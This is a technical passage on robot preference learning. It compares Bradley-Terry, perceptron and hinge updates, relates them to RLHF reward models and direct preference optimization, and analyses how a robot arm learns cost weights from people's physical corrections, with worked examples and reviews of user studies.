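The Bradley-Terry model is the noisily rational formula with only two paths to choose from. Write D for the feature difference Φ(ξ_r) − Φ(ξ_h), so that w·D is how much more ξ_r costs than ξ_h under the weights w. The probability that the person prefers ξ_h is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·D))

This is the logistic function of β w·D. It equals 0.5 when the two paths have equal cost and approaches 1 as the cost of ξ_r increases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

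The robot looks for weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible, so it minimizes −ln p, added up over all the comparisons. If σ(z) is the logistic function of z, the slope of ln σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). Here z is β w·D, whose gradient with respect to w is βD, so the chain rule gives

gradient of ln p = β(1 − p)D

The update moves the weights along this gradient, with a step size η:

w ← w + ηβ(1 − p)D

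The update has the same direction as in coactive learning, but it is scaled by 1 − p, the probability the model gave to the choice the person did not make. The weights hardly move if p was 0.99 and take almost the full step if p was 0.01. The largest steps therefore come from pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Pairs with similar scores get only about half a step, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the factor as largest for them.

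### One correction under three rules

Suppose the robot in the laptop scene has weights w = (1, 0), and the person corrects A to B. The feature difference is D = (−0.2, +0.5), so w·D = −0.2. We can apply three rules to this correction, all with step size 1.

The perceptron rule, which is the coactive rule, takes the full step. The hinge rule takes the full step if w·D is below a margin, here 0.5, and otherwise does nothing. The logistic rule with β = 1 gives B a probability of 0.45, so it takes 0.55 of the full step.

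The table shows the weights if the robot stores this correction and uses it repeatedly, along with the path it would then choose.

| Times used | Perceptron | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.5), B | (0.8, 0.5), B | (0.890, 0.275), A |
| 2 | (0.6, 1.0), C | (0.6, 1.0), C | (0.788, 0.530), B |
| 3 | (0.4, 1.5), C | (0.4, 1.5), C | (0.693, 0.767), B |
| 4 | (0.2, 2.0), C | (0.4, 1.5), C | (0.606, 0.986), C |
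| 6 | (−0.2, 3.0), C | (0.4, 1.5), C | (0.448, 1.380), C |

The logistic rule leaves the robot on A after one use and moves it to B on the second. The hinge rule stops updating after three uses, when A's cost is 0.67 higher than B's. The perceptron and logistic rules never stop updating. The perceptron makes the weight on length negative on the sixth use, and the logistic rule does so on the fourteenth.

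All three rules eventually choose C, although the person only compared A with B. That suits this person, but someone who wanted B most would get C too.

The hinge rule in the table never returns to B because it requires B to beat only A. Maximum-margin planning also uses a hinge loss, but it returned to B when B was its target because it requires B to beat every path. A logistic rule that treated B as the person's choice from all three paths would also end up at B. The designer therefore chooses separately which alternatives the person's path has to beat and how the step shrinks once it beats them.

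### Why fresh corrections hide the difference

The perceptron and logistic rules behave alike when each correction is new and the planner is exact. In that case w·D is zero or negative, as in the coactive regret proof, so the logistic function gives p ≤ 0.5, and 1 − p is at least 0.5 and below 1. With β = 1 and equal step sizes, the logistic step is therefore at least half the size of the perceptron step but always smaller than it.

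With the perceptron, the robot needed two corrections to reach C in the laptop scene. With the logistic rule, it needs each of them twice, and total regret is 2.4 instead of 1.2. Doubling the logistic rule's step size removes the difference in this scene, and the robot again reaches C after two corrections.

We can adapt the coactive regret proof in the same way. The logistic steps are no longer than the perceptron's, so the same limit on the length of the weights applies. Each correction moves the weights towards the true ones by at least half as much as a perceptron step would. So if every correction is a real improvement, the upper bound on regret is at most twice the perceptron's.

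This changes when the planner is inexact, because the robot's weights may already favour the person's path. If they do, w·D is positive, and the logistic rule takes less than half a step while the perceptron still takes a full one. A smaller step seems right, because the error comes from the planner's search, not the weights.

It also prevents one of the problems that inexact planning causes for the perceptron. Each update adds two terms to the squared length of the weights: the squared length of the step and 2(1 − p)w·D. With β = 1, the second term never exceeds about 0.56, however badly the planner fails, so the weights can't grow much faster than with an exact planner. The regret bound still does not carry over, because the robot may learn almost nothing from a correction if its weights already favour the corrected path but its planner cannot find it.

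### When people contradict themselves

Suppose a person chooses between A and B many times and picks B nine times in ten. For the logistic rule with β = 1, the average update is

0.9(1 − p)D − 0.1pD = (0.9 − p)D

This is zero when p = 0.9. The fit therefore settles where A costs ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20, more than B.

Under the hinge rule, the cost difference settles at the margin. If the person picks B nine times in ten, those nine answers raise the difference while it is below the margin, and the other one lowers it. Above the margin, only the contrary answers change the difference, and they lower it. The same happens if the person picks B six times in ten, so the size of the difference doesn't show how often the person chose B.

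The perceptron adds a full step for each answer in favour of B and subtracts one for each answer in favour of A. The net change averages 0.8D per answer, and the cost difference keeps growing. (The classical perceptron, which updates only when its current weights put the pair in the wrong order, would instead hover around a tie.)

| How often the person picks B | Logistic fit | Hinge fit | Perceptron after 100 answers |
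|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 9 in 10 | 2.20 | 0.5 | 23.0 |
| 99 in 100 | 4.60 | 0.5 | 28.2 |

These are the extra costs of A over B, without regularization. The size of a single difference doesn't change which of the two paths the planner ranks higher, but it matters when the robot combines several comparisons.

Suppose the person answers many questions comparing A with B and equally many comparing B with C, and chooses exactly as the noisily rational model predicts with weights (1, 2) and β = 1. They pick B over A 69% of the time and C over B 55% of the time. To match these rates, the logistic fit must give A a cost 0.8 higher than B's, and B a cost 0.2 higher than C's. Only the weights (1, 2) produce both differences, so the fit recovers the person's own weights.

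The hinge fit pushes both differences toward 0.5, which gives weights of about (−0.71, 0.71). It treats a 55% preference as equal in strength to a 69% one. The perceptron, starting from (1, 0), reaches about (−10.6, 22.0) after 100 answers to each question. All three sets of weights select C in this scene, but in a room with no laptop, the hinge and perceptron weights would select the longest path available.

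The logistic rule learns from the person's mistakes here. Answers without mistakes would show only that r, the weight on exposure divided by the weight on length, is at least 4/3. But a 55% preference is two standard errors from an even split only after about 400 answers, which is more than anyone will give about one laptop. In practice, the robot has to pool answers from many scenes that share the same features.

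The fit also depends on how the person errs. A wrong value of β only rescales the weights. If one answer in ten is random and the fit doesn't account for this, the weights come out at about (0.88, 1.78), and their ratio is still close to 2. Consistent bias is more dangerous. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that not knowing how a teacher errs could lead to poor inferences about what the teacher wants.

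If the answers never conflict, the logistic loss has no minimum, because larger weights always raise p a little. The weights keep growing, but more and more slowly. After 1,000 uses of the correction from A to B, the logistic rule gives A a cost about 5.7 higher than B's, while the perceptron gives a difference of 290. Regularizing the weights or fixing the length of the weight vector stops the growth.

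### One family of losses

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, place the perceptron, hinge and logistic losses in a single family. Throughout the family, the gradient is the model's prediction minus the target. With costs and features, this means that

change in weights = predicted features − features of the person's path

The perceptron takes its predicted features from the planner's path. The hinge loss takes them from the path the planner finds after subtracting the loss from the costs. The logistic loss averages the features of all the options, weighted by their probabilities. With only two options, that average is pΦ(ξ_h) + (1 − p)Φ(ξ_r), and subtracting Φ(ξ_h) leaves (1 − p)D, the same step as before.

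The amount of computation depends on the number of options. As *SparseMAP* (2018) points out, the perceptron and hinge losses need only the single best output, whereas a logistic loss over all outputs needs averages over them. For routes on a map, the first two losses need one call to the planner, while the logistic loss needs a weighted average over an enormous number of routes. A comparison avoids this problem because it has only two options.

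Blondel and colleagues also prove that no loss with a margin can be a proper composite loss, meaning one that recovers true probabilities. This is why the hinge fit stayed at 0.5 for every row of the table. A designer who wants the robot to estimate the probability of a preference therefore needs a loss other than the hinge.

### A surrogate loss for any feedback

In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) derive the coactive update from a loss function. Their three-step meta-algorithm covers many kinds of feedback.

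1. Convert the feedback into a pseudo-loss, which gives every path a number and is lowest for the path the feedback favours.
2. Find a surrogate, a convex function of the weights that is never smaller than the pseudo-loss.
3. Take a gradient step on the surrogate, or use any other online learning algorithm.

The regret analysis relies on three assumptions. The first, as in coactive learning, is that the path with the lowest pseudo-loss closes at least a share α of the gap between the robot's path and the best one. The second is that the pseudo-loss rises steeply enough to cover the true loss, and the third is that some weights keep the total surrogate loss small. Under these assumptions, average regret falls in proportion to 1/(α√T).

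For a corrected path, the pseudo-loss is 0 for the path the person gave and 1 for every other. Written in costs, the surrogate is

ℓ(w) = 1 − w·D

With an exact planner, w·D is never positive, so ℓ is at least 1 and the surrogate stays above the pseudo-loss. The surrogate's gradient is −D, so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds D to the weights, which is the coactive update.

The general guarantee gives no useful bound for this surrogate, which equals 1 even in rounds where the robot already takes the person's path. Over T rounds the losses can add up to T, so the bound allows an average regret that never falls. Schmittle and colleagues call it vacuous and use the original coactive proof instead. Their derivation relates the update to other methods but does not strengthen its guarantee.

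Replacing the surrogate gives the other two rules. The hinge rule with a margin of 1 comes from max(0, 1 − w·D), which has the same slope until w·D reaches 1 and is flat afterwards. The other rule comes from the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−w·D)), whose slope approaches zero gradually as w·D increases.

Losey and colleagues derived the full step in a different way, starting from a noisily rational model in which the person chooses from all possible paths. They replaced the model's denominator with an approximation around the robot's own path. The result is proportional to exp(w·D), apart from a term for the person's effort that does not depend on w. Its logarithm is linear in w, so the factor 1 − p disappears from the update. This derivation depends on the approximation, which lets the "probability" rise above 1.

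When a person prefers one path to another, the meta-algorithm sets the pseudo-loss of any path ξ to its distance in feature space from the preferred path minus its distance from the rejected one. For B over A, this gives 0.54 for A, −0.54 for B and −0.50 for C. No path can score lower than the preferred one, so B becomes the target. The person said only that B was better than A, but the conversion treats B as the best path, which is the same assumption that pulled maximum-margin planning back from C.

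The printed formula for the general hinge loss suits a planner that minimizes w·φ, but the paper's policies maximize it, so the signs are worth checking when implementing the method.

Schmittle and colleagues tested the meta-algorithm on a simulated racecar that drove through three houses and chose among 64 short paths at each step. Simulated teachers gave it one of three kinds of feedback: the best of the 64 paths, a choice between the robot's path and a random one, or a hint such as "avoid doors". In the house where the teacher wanted to avoid doors, all three brought the true loss close to zero within 5,000 steps. The robot consistently needed the fewest corrections when the teacher showed it the best path. Neither comparisons nor hints clearly ranked second across tasks.

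In the other two houses, the loss levelled off well above zero. The researchers attribute this to the teachers tolerating too much error and no longer correcting it. Coactive learning has the same limit when a person gives up at B. Because the teachers were programs whose preferences matched the robot's features, the experiment can't show which kind of feedback people find easiest to give.

### Neural networks in place of weights

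The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require a weighted sum. Any function c(ξ) that gives a path a cost can replace w·Φ(ξ), including a neural network. The gradient of ln p with respect to the network's parameters is then

β(1 − p)(∇c(ξ_r) − ∇c(ξ_h))

When the cost is a weighted sum of features, ∇c(ξ) is Φ(ξ), and the update reduces to the earlier formula. The network can learn from raw observations without a list of features, but its loss is not convex in the parameters and the regret bounds no longer apply.

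Christiano and colleagues used this approach to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. The system showed a person two one- to two-second clips, and the person picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The network assigned a reward to each moment, and the sum of these rewards over a clip replaced the negative cost. Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained a policy to maximize the predicted reward, and the policy produced new clips to compare.

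"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human answers each. At three to five seconds per answer, each task took between 35 minutes and an hour of human time. Across the robot tasks and Atari games, between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks. The system also learned new behaviour, such as a backflip, from about an hour of feedback.

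To limit overfitting, Christiano and colleagues averaged several networks and held out about 37% of the data from each one to set the strength of regularization. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability of the chosen answer from p to 0.05 + 0.9p. This reduces the effect of a mistaken answer, especially one that contradicts a confident prediction. If the network puts the chosen clip 5 units of reward below the other one, the gradient with respect to the reward difference has size 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 0.11 under the modified loss.

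The same loss is now standard for language models, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for learning rewards from pairs of responses. Developers usually take a trained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) did this with a 72-billion-parameter model and got the best results from a single pass through the comparisons. This result is consistent with the danger of replaying old data, although a network this large could also have memorized its examples.

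The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than reading its scores as absolute measurements.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a choice between two options also leaves out the reason for it. The person in the laptop scene may have picked B because it was safer, but a network trained only on the choice might learn to score longer paths higher. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask people to name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and to compare two robot trajectories on each one. They train a single network on all the answers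 with the Bradley-Terry loss, giving it the name of the quality along with the trajectory. They then train a policy to act according to a target score for each quality.

On four real and two simulated tasks, this system did 38 percentage points better than methods that used sparse rewards or a single overall preference. The figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra answers and how much from giving the policy several targets. Still, the approach addresses a weakness of overall comparisons, because one path is often faster and the other safer, and a single preference can't record both.

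Some recent robot systems do not use the Bradley-Terry loss. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. Their network takes two videos together as input and predicts which one shows the task done better. On scenes outside the training data, its rewards ranked trajectories more accurately than those of a version that used the Bradley-Terry loss and scored each video separately. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree and has a maximum of 1, was 0.64 for their network and 0.33 for the Bradley-Terry version.

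A planner can't use such a comparison directly, because it needs a cost for each path and the comparison requires two paths. Robometer instead gets its rewards from another part of the network, which estimates progress in a single video. Its training pairs came from success labels, mismatched instructions and videos played backwards, not from people's opinions. The result is good evidence about recognizing whether a robot finished a task, but weaker evidence about learning whether someone minds a cup passing over a laptop.

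Developers can also skip the cost function and train a policy directly. In direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, the cost of a path ξ is −τ ln(π(ξ)/π₀(ξ)), where π(ξ) is the probability that the policy produces the path, π₀(ξ) is the probability under a fixed reference policy, and τ is a constant. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss with this cost raises the probability of the preferred path and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is again scaled by 1 − p. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalized robot manipulation, cites both this method and GRAPE, which aligns robot policies with preferences. Other systems learn from interventions on real arms. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats the interventions as preferences during policy training, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*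 (2026) uses the preferences they imply to adjust training on five tasks. A policy may be enough for one task, but direct preference optimization doesn't produce a separate cost function that a planner could use in another room.

### What each rule assumes

The rules also differ in who supplies the two paths. In coactive learning, the person provides one of them. Shivaswamy and Joachims contrast this with dueling bandits, a related problem in which the algorithm picks both. Christiano and colleagues also had the system pick both clips, which lets it select pairs for which its predictions are uncertain. But, as with a ranked list, the person can't ask for a path that the system never shows.

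| | Maximum-margin planning | Coactive learning | Logistic preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the feedback means | This path is the best | This path is better than the robot's | The person chose this path from two, and usually chooses the cheaper one |
| Who picks the two paths | The person gives one, and the planner finds its strongest rival | The robot plans one, and the person gives the other | Usually the system picks both |
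| Noise | A path may miss its margin, at a price | Poor corrections add to the regret bound | Mistakes are likelier when costs are close |
| Exact planner | Needed during training | Needed for the regret bound | Not needed to fit the weights |
| Guarantee | Bounded difference from the person's paths | Average regret falls as 1/√T if the corrections are good enough | Recovers the weights, up to scale, if the model is right and the comparisons are varied and numerous |

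The perceptron is a strong choice for a robot arm that uses each push once and discards it, because it is simple, has a regret bound and doesn't require a value for β. If the robot stores its data, or if several people with different habits correct it, the logistic rule with some regularization is safer because conflicting answers then balance at a finite cost difference.

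## Learning from pushes while the robot moves

Coactive learning and maximum-margin planning mostly improve the robot's next trip with the cup. Losey and colleagues wanted the arm to improve during the same trip, so that a person could push it away from the laptop, let go and watch it finish correctly. Their robot uses the perceptron update, which they derived by describing the ideal response to a push, then simplifying it until a real arm could compute it while moving.

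### The person's weights as a hidden state

The starting point is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. The state here has two parts. The robot can measure the positions and velocities of its joints, but it can't measure the person's true weights, which stay the same throughout the task. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the weights, and each push changes that belief by Bayes' rule:

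new belief in w ∝ P(push | w) × old belief in w

The robot's cost at each moment is w·φ(x) + λ‖u_h‖², where φ(x) is the feature vector of the current state and u_h is the person's push, measured as torques at the joints. The second term penalizes the person's effort, so the ideal robot does the task correctly and needs little pushing.

Bayes' rule also requires the probability of a push given the weights. For this, Losey and colleagues apply the noisily rational model to the total cost over the rest of the task. They assume that the robot will behave perfectly after the push. This is optimistic, since someone who expects the arm to drift back may push harder or longer than the model predicts.

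Solving the POMDP would give the best response to every push, but it would take far too long for an arm that has to respond within milliseconds to seconds. For an arm with seven joints and two features, the state has 16 dimensions, made up of seven joint positions, seven joint velocities and two feature weights. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state.

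### What the real-time version leaves out

The QMDP approximation separates learning from planning by assuming that the robot will know the true weights at the next time step. Gathering information then has no value, so the robot plans as if nobody will touch it and updates its belief only when someone does. It never tries a slightly different movement to see how the person reacts. It also never plans a path that relies on the person to move the arm, which seems a sensible restriction.

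The robot then replaces its belief with a single estimate, the most probable weights given the pushes so far. This estimate doesn't show whether those weights are nearly certain or only slightly more probable than others.

Finally, it plans one path instead of working out the best action for every possible state. A controller keeps the arm near this path with the torque

K(q_r − q) + B(q̇_r − q̇)

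Here q and q̇ are the actual joint positions and velocities, and q_r and q̇_r are the planned ones. K sets the stiffness of the spring and B sets the damping.

The robot interprets a push in terms of paths too. It bends its planned path ξ_r into a corrected path ξ_h with the deformation formula, and gives the corrected path the probability

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, w) = exp(−w·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(−w·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ

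This is the noisily rational model with an added penalty for bending the path.

After each update, the robot replans the whole path from start to goal, including the part it has already passed. If it replanned from the arm's current position, the arm would always be on the planned path, and the spring would never resist the person's hand. Losey and colleagues kept the resistance because it lets people feel where the path lies and whether they need to push again.

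### From the likelihood to the update

The integral runs over every possible path, so the robot can't calculate it exactly. Laplace's method approximates it by expanding the exponent around one path, up to the second-order terms, which turns the integrand into a Gaussian with a known integral. Losey and colleagues expand around the robot's own path and obtain

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, w) ≈ exp(w·D − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²), with D = Φ(ξ_r) − Φ(ξ_h)

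They also give the weights a Gaussian prior with variance α, centred on the robot's starting weights w₀. If Dₜ is the feature difference from correction t, the most probable weights maximize

Σ w·Dₜ − ‖w − w₀‖² / 2α

The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on w. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = w₀ + αΣDₜ, and the robot can apply this one correction at a time:

w ← w + αD

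The step size α is therefore the variance of the prior, so a robot that starts out less certain takes larger steps.

Losey and colleagues equate this rule with the preference perceptron when ξ_h is the robot's path with one waypoint corrected, and with online maximum-margin planning without its loss function when ξ_h counts as a new demonstration. The perceptron's regret bound applies to this rule under its usual conditions, which are that the planner is exact and the pushes improve the path enough.

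One practical difference is that a push lasts for some time. The robot updates its weights at every time step of contact, so holding the arm for longer changes the weights more, whether or not the person intends it. The update rule does not use the time at which the person stepped in, although *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* found that timing informative.

### Expanding around the wrong path

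Laplace's method normally expands around the peak of the function. The robot's path ξ_r is the peak only for its current weights, because the planner used those weights to choose it. For any other weights, the cost has a slope at ξ_r, and the approximation should include that slope.

We write g for that slope and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the bracketed cost, w·Φ(ξ) + λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖², at ξ_r. Carrying out the Gaussian integral in full multiplies the likelihood by exp(−½gᵀH⁻¹g) and by the square root of the determinant of H, up to a constant factor. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) includes both the slope and the curvature in an expansion of the same kind, but the formula that Losey and colleagues use omits them.

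A small example shows when this matters. Suppose the robot can shift its path s centimetres away from a laptop, and the cost is ½s² + w(10 − s), where 10 − s measures closeness to the laptop and w is its unknown weight. The best shift is w centimetres. The robot's initial estimate of w is 0, the person's true weight is 3, and every push shifts the path to exactly s = 3. We leave out the effort term. Because the cost is quadratic and its curvature doesn't depend on w, the slope factor is the only thing missing.

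| Prior variance α | Update, after one push | Update, after two pushes | With the slope factor, after one push | With the slope factor, after two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 7.50 | −3.75 | 2.14 | 2.50 |

With a small α, the two calculations nearly agree. Without the slope factor, an α of 2.5 makes the update overshoot to 7.5, the person pushes the arm back, and the next update overshoots further in the other direction. These swings grow whenever α is above 2. With the slope factor, the estimate approaches 3 without passing it, however large α is.

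The missing term has zero slope at the current weights and grows only with the square of the distance from them. The update therefore starts in the right direction, and a robot that takes small steps and replans after each one loses little by omitting the term. The curvature factor can change the direction somewhat, but not by much if people rarely choose paths far from the best. We can trust the rule as a small gradient step, but if the robot starts out very unsure, we can't trust it to estimate the most probable weights.

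### Testing the approximation and the robot

Losey and colleagues first simulated a point robot carrying a cup across a plane. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table, and guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far from the desired path. One version of the robot kept a belief over two possible weights, 0 and 1, and initially assigned a 10% probability to 1. It learned faster than a version that kept only a single best estimate, and the person corrected it at one fewer time step. When the simulated person followed the noisily rational model instead, normalized regret was 0.55 with the belief and 0.62 with the single estimate.

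The gap was small compared with the regret of a robot that didn't learn. But both learning robots used QMDP, so the comparison measures only the performance lost to the later simplifications. It doesn't measure the loss from separating learning from planning, because nobody solved the full POMDP.

To test whether the robot needs to learn weights at all, another simulation compared a robot that learned them with one that only followed the bent path. The robot that learned avoided the laptop after four corrections. The other needed more because each correction changed its path only locally, and it had no weights with which to replan the rest.

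The first study with people, which Bajcsy and colleagues originally reported in 2017, compared learning from pushes with impedance control, which returns the arm to its old path like a spring. Ten people with technical backgrounds used a seven-jointed JACO2 arm that started out moving incorrectly under both methods. It tilted a cup in one task, carried the cup too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task twice with each method. The researchers showed people the desired path beforehand and asked them to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible.

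Learning reduced the total force people applied, the time they spent pushing and the cost of the resulting path (p < 0.0001 for each). On scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better, ratings rose from 1.70 to 5.10 for how well the robot understood the person, from 1.25 to 5.10 for how little correction it needed, and from 1.80 to 4.80 for collaboration.

People did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". This fits a planner that switches to a quite different path once the weights pass a threshold, as the robot in the laptop scene does at r = 4/3.

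The p-values for force, time and cost are probably too small, because the analysis seems to treat all 120 runs as independent although they came from ten people. The effects are large enough that the conclusion is unlikely to change. A more important limit is that the baseline, impedance control, cannot learn, so the study shows that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them, but not that this update is better than another. Each task also had only one unknown weight, and the cost measure covered only the feature that needed fixing.

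### Learning things the person did not mean

When several weights are unknown, a push can teach the robot something the person did not intend. Someone who presses a cup down towards the table may also tilt it by accident. The ordinary update, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning, then changes the weight on tilt as well as the weight on height, and the person has to make further corrections to undo the mistake.

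Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature. Ideally, the robot would identify that feature by calculating how the features of its path would shift if each weight changed slightly, then picking the weight whose shift best matches the observed feature difference. This calculation is too slow to do during a push. The researchers therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, and they rescale the features to be equally sensitive. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

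In a simulation with three features, the weight on path length was fixed and the simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table. When the person's corrections were perfect, the all-at-once and one-at-a-time rules gave identical results. When the corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards the person's own body, the person had to correct the all-at-once robot at an average of 5.24 time steps over 100 simulations, but the one-at-a-time robot at only 3.56. This noise included the kind of accident that the one-at-a-time rule is designed to ignore, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

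Losey and colleagues then tested both rules with 12 people, who each used both rules on two tasks. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high, but its other weights were right. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

| Measure | Height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Height of the path planned with the final weights | One-at-a-time worse | One-at-a-time better |
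| Cup angle on that path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
| Total distance the weights moved | Shorter with one-at-a-time | No significant difference |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

One-at-a-time learning kept the cup angle right when it was already right, but it did worse at fixing the height. This is probably because some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the robot updated the wrong weight.

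Better weights did not reduce the person's work. The rules also did not differ overall in the regret of the path the arm actually followed, although their relative performance differed between the tasks. The gain on the harder task would mainly appear if the robot kept its final weights and repeated the task, which the study did not test.

People rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at changing what they wanted it to change (p = 0.03) and said they were less likely to have to undo what it had learned (p < 0.01). They did not feel more successful at teaching it. The researchers had told them which rule the robot was using and how that rule worked, which could have influenced the ratings.

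### When the largest change is not the intended one

The laptop scene shows how the rule can go wrong even when a person's corrections are perfect. The correction from A to B changes length by 0.2 and exposure by 0.5, so the robot updates the weight on exposure. With a step size of 1, the weights become (1, 0.5), and the robot picks B. The person then corrects B to C because they want less exposure. That correction changes exposure by 0.3 but length by 0.4, so the robot reduces the weight on length instead and stays on B.

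| Correction | All-at-once | One-at-a-time | Length weight held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | (0.8, 0.5), B | (1, 0.5), B | (1, 0.5), B |
| B to C | (0.4, 0.8), C | (0.6, 0.5), B | (1, 0.8), B |
| B to C again | not needed | (0.2, 0.5), C | (1, 1.1), B |
| B to C a third time | not needed | not needed | (1, 1.4), C |

Rescaling doesn't help here. If we divide each feature by its range over the three paths, the correction from B to C changes length by 0.67 and exposure by 0.38, so the rule still picks length.

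The person deliberately accepts the extra length to keep the robot away from the laptop, whereas a tilted cup is an accident. That choice is evidence about how the two features compare. All-at-once learning uses this evidence, but one-at-a-time learning discards half of it. Holding the length weight fixed, as Losey and colleagues did in their simulations, makes the robot learn about exposure from every correction, though in this scene it also takes longer. One-at-a-time learning therefore suits features that people disturb by accident better than features that they deliberately trade against each other.

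### Pushes that only make sense together

Some corrections make the path worse before they make it better, such as the push on one robot arm that squeezes the grocery bag. One-at-a-time learning does not solve this, because the squeeze may be the largest change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* instead scores all K corrections together. Written in costs, the evidence for weights w is

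E(w) = −Σ ρ^(K−t) w·Φ(ξ_h,t) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖²

Here ξ_h,t is the path after correction t, and aₜ is the force the person applied. The number ρ gives earlier paths less influence, and γ sets the penalty for effort. Both the intermediate paths and the final one count because people avoid crushing the groceries even briefly.

Suppose the bag starts unsqueezed, 2 units from the right goal. The first push leaves it 1 unit away and squeezed by 1 unit, and the second brings it to the goal and restores its shape. If the person's weights are 1 for distance and 1.5 for squeezing, the first push raises the cost from 2 to 2.5. A robot that learned from this push alone would take it as evidence that the person doesn't mind squeezing.

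If we ignore effort and set ρ to 1, the costs after the two pushes add up to 2.5 + 0 = 2.5, compared with 2 + 2 = 4 for leaving the bag alone. The squeeze is therefore consistent with caring about the bag, provided no better pair of pushes was available. The two pushes don't prove that the person cares, because someone indifferent to squeezing could also have made them, but they no longer misleadingly suggest that the person doesn't care.

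The robot has to compare the observed sequence of corrections with those the person could have made. It divides exp(E(w)) by exp(E*(w)), where E*(w) is the highest evidence that any sequence of K corrections could achieve under the same weights w. Because it uses the best sequence for each candidate w, it avoids the problem of expanding around the robot's current path. In the one-dimensional laptop example, this division restores the missing slope factor exactly.

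Finding E*(w) requires choosing both when and how hard to push. The algorithm tries random sets of times and optimizes the forces for each. It does this in advance for a limited number of candidate weights, so it only has to score the observed sequence while the person is pushing. The stored results depend on the robot's initial path, so the algorithm must recompute them for a new task.

The researchers compared this method with one that treated corrections as independent and one that used only the final path. Fifteen people corrected simulated robots in a web browser, and nine pushed two real arms carrying a grocery bag. With a single simulated robot, the final path was nearly as informative as the sequence of corrections, because people could correct the whole path almost perfectly. The final path was much less informative with two robots.

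| Method, on the real arms | How often it identified the right weights |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% |
| Final path only | 53% |
| Independent corrections | 31% |

Treating the pushes as independent did no better than guessing among the three candidates, which would be right 33% of the time. The researchers chose a task in which nobody could fix everything with one push, which favours their method. Choosing among three prepared candidates is also easier than finding continuous weights. The result is still a good reason to consider pushes together when the person can't reach everything that needs correcting.

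### Making the update more stable

In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) handled imperfect pushes differently. They examined when an update brings the robot's estimated weights closer to the true ones, then trained a correction to the update so that this happens more often.

Let e = w* − w be the difference between the true weights and the robot's. The update w ← w + αD reduces the length of e if

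α‖D‖² < 2e·D

In the one-dimensional example above, this condition requires α to be below 2, the same value at which the swings begin to grow. We can also connect the condition to coactive learning by writing e·D as w*·D − w·D. The first term is the true improvement, and with an exact planner w·D is never positive, so subtracting it never lowers the total. Any true improvement therefore brings the weights closer to w* if the step is small enough.

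A push can also be harmful. Suppose the robot has weights (0.4, 0.8) and takes C, and someone bumps the arm into B. Then e·D is −0.12, so the update moves away from the true weights for every positive step size. With a step size of 1, the robot goes back to B.

StROL trains a small neural network before anyone touches the robot, then adds the network's output to the ordinary update. The designer supplies a prior over the weights people are likely to have and a model of how they push. The training program draws true weights from the prior, simulates noisy pushes, and adjusts the network to minimize the average of α‖D̃‖² − 2e·D̃, where D̃ is the combined update.

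The network's output can't be longer than the original update, so it can cancel a mistaken update or turn it by up to a right angle, but not reverse it. This limit keeps the prior from completely overriding the person's corrections. Without it, the robot might always settle on weights the designer expected, no matter how people pushed it.

The simulated person chooses the action that brings the robot's estimate closest to the true weights, as if they knew the learning rule, and noise is then added to that action. Real people are more likely to push towards a better path. The condition also measures distance between weight vectors, so it counts an estimate of (2, 4) as an error when the true weights are (1, 2), although both give the same plan.

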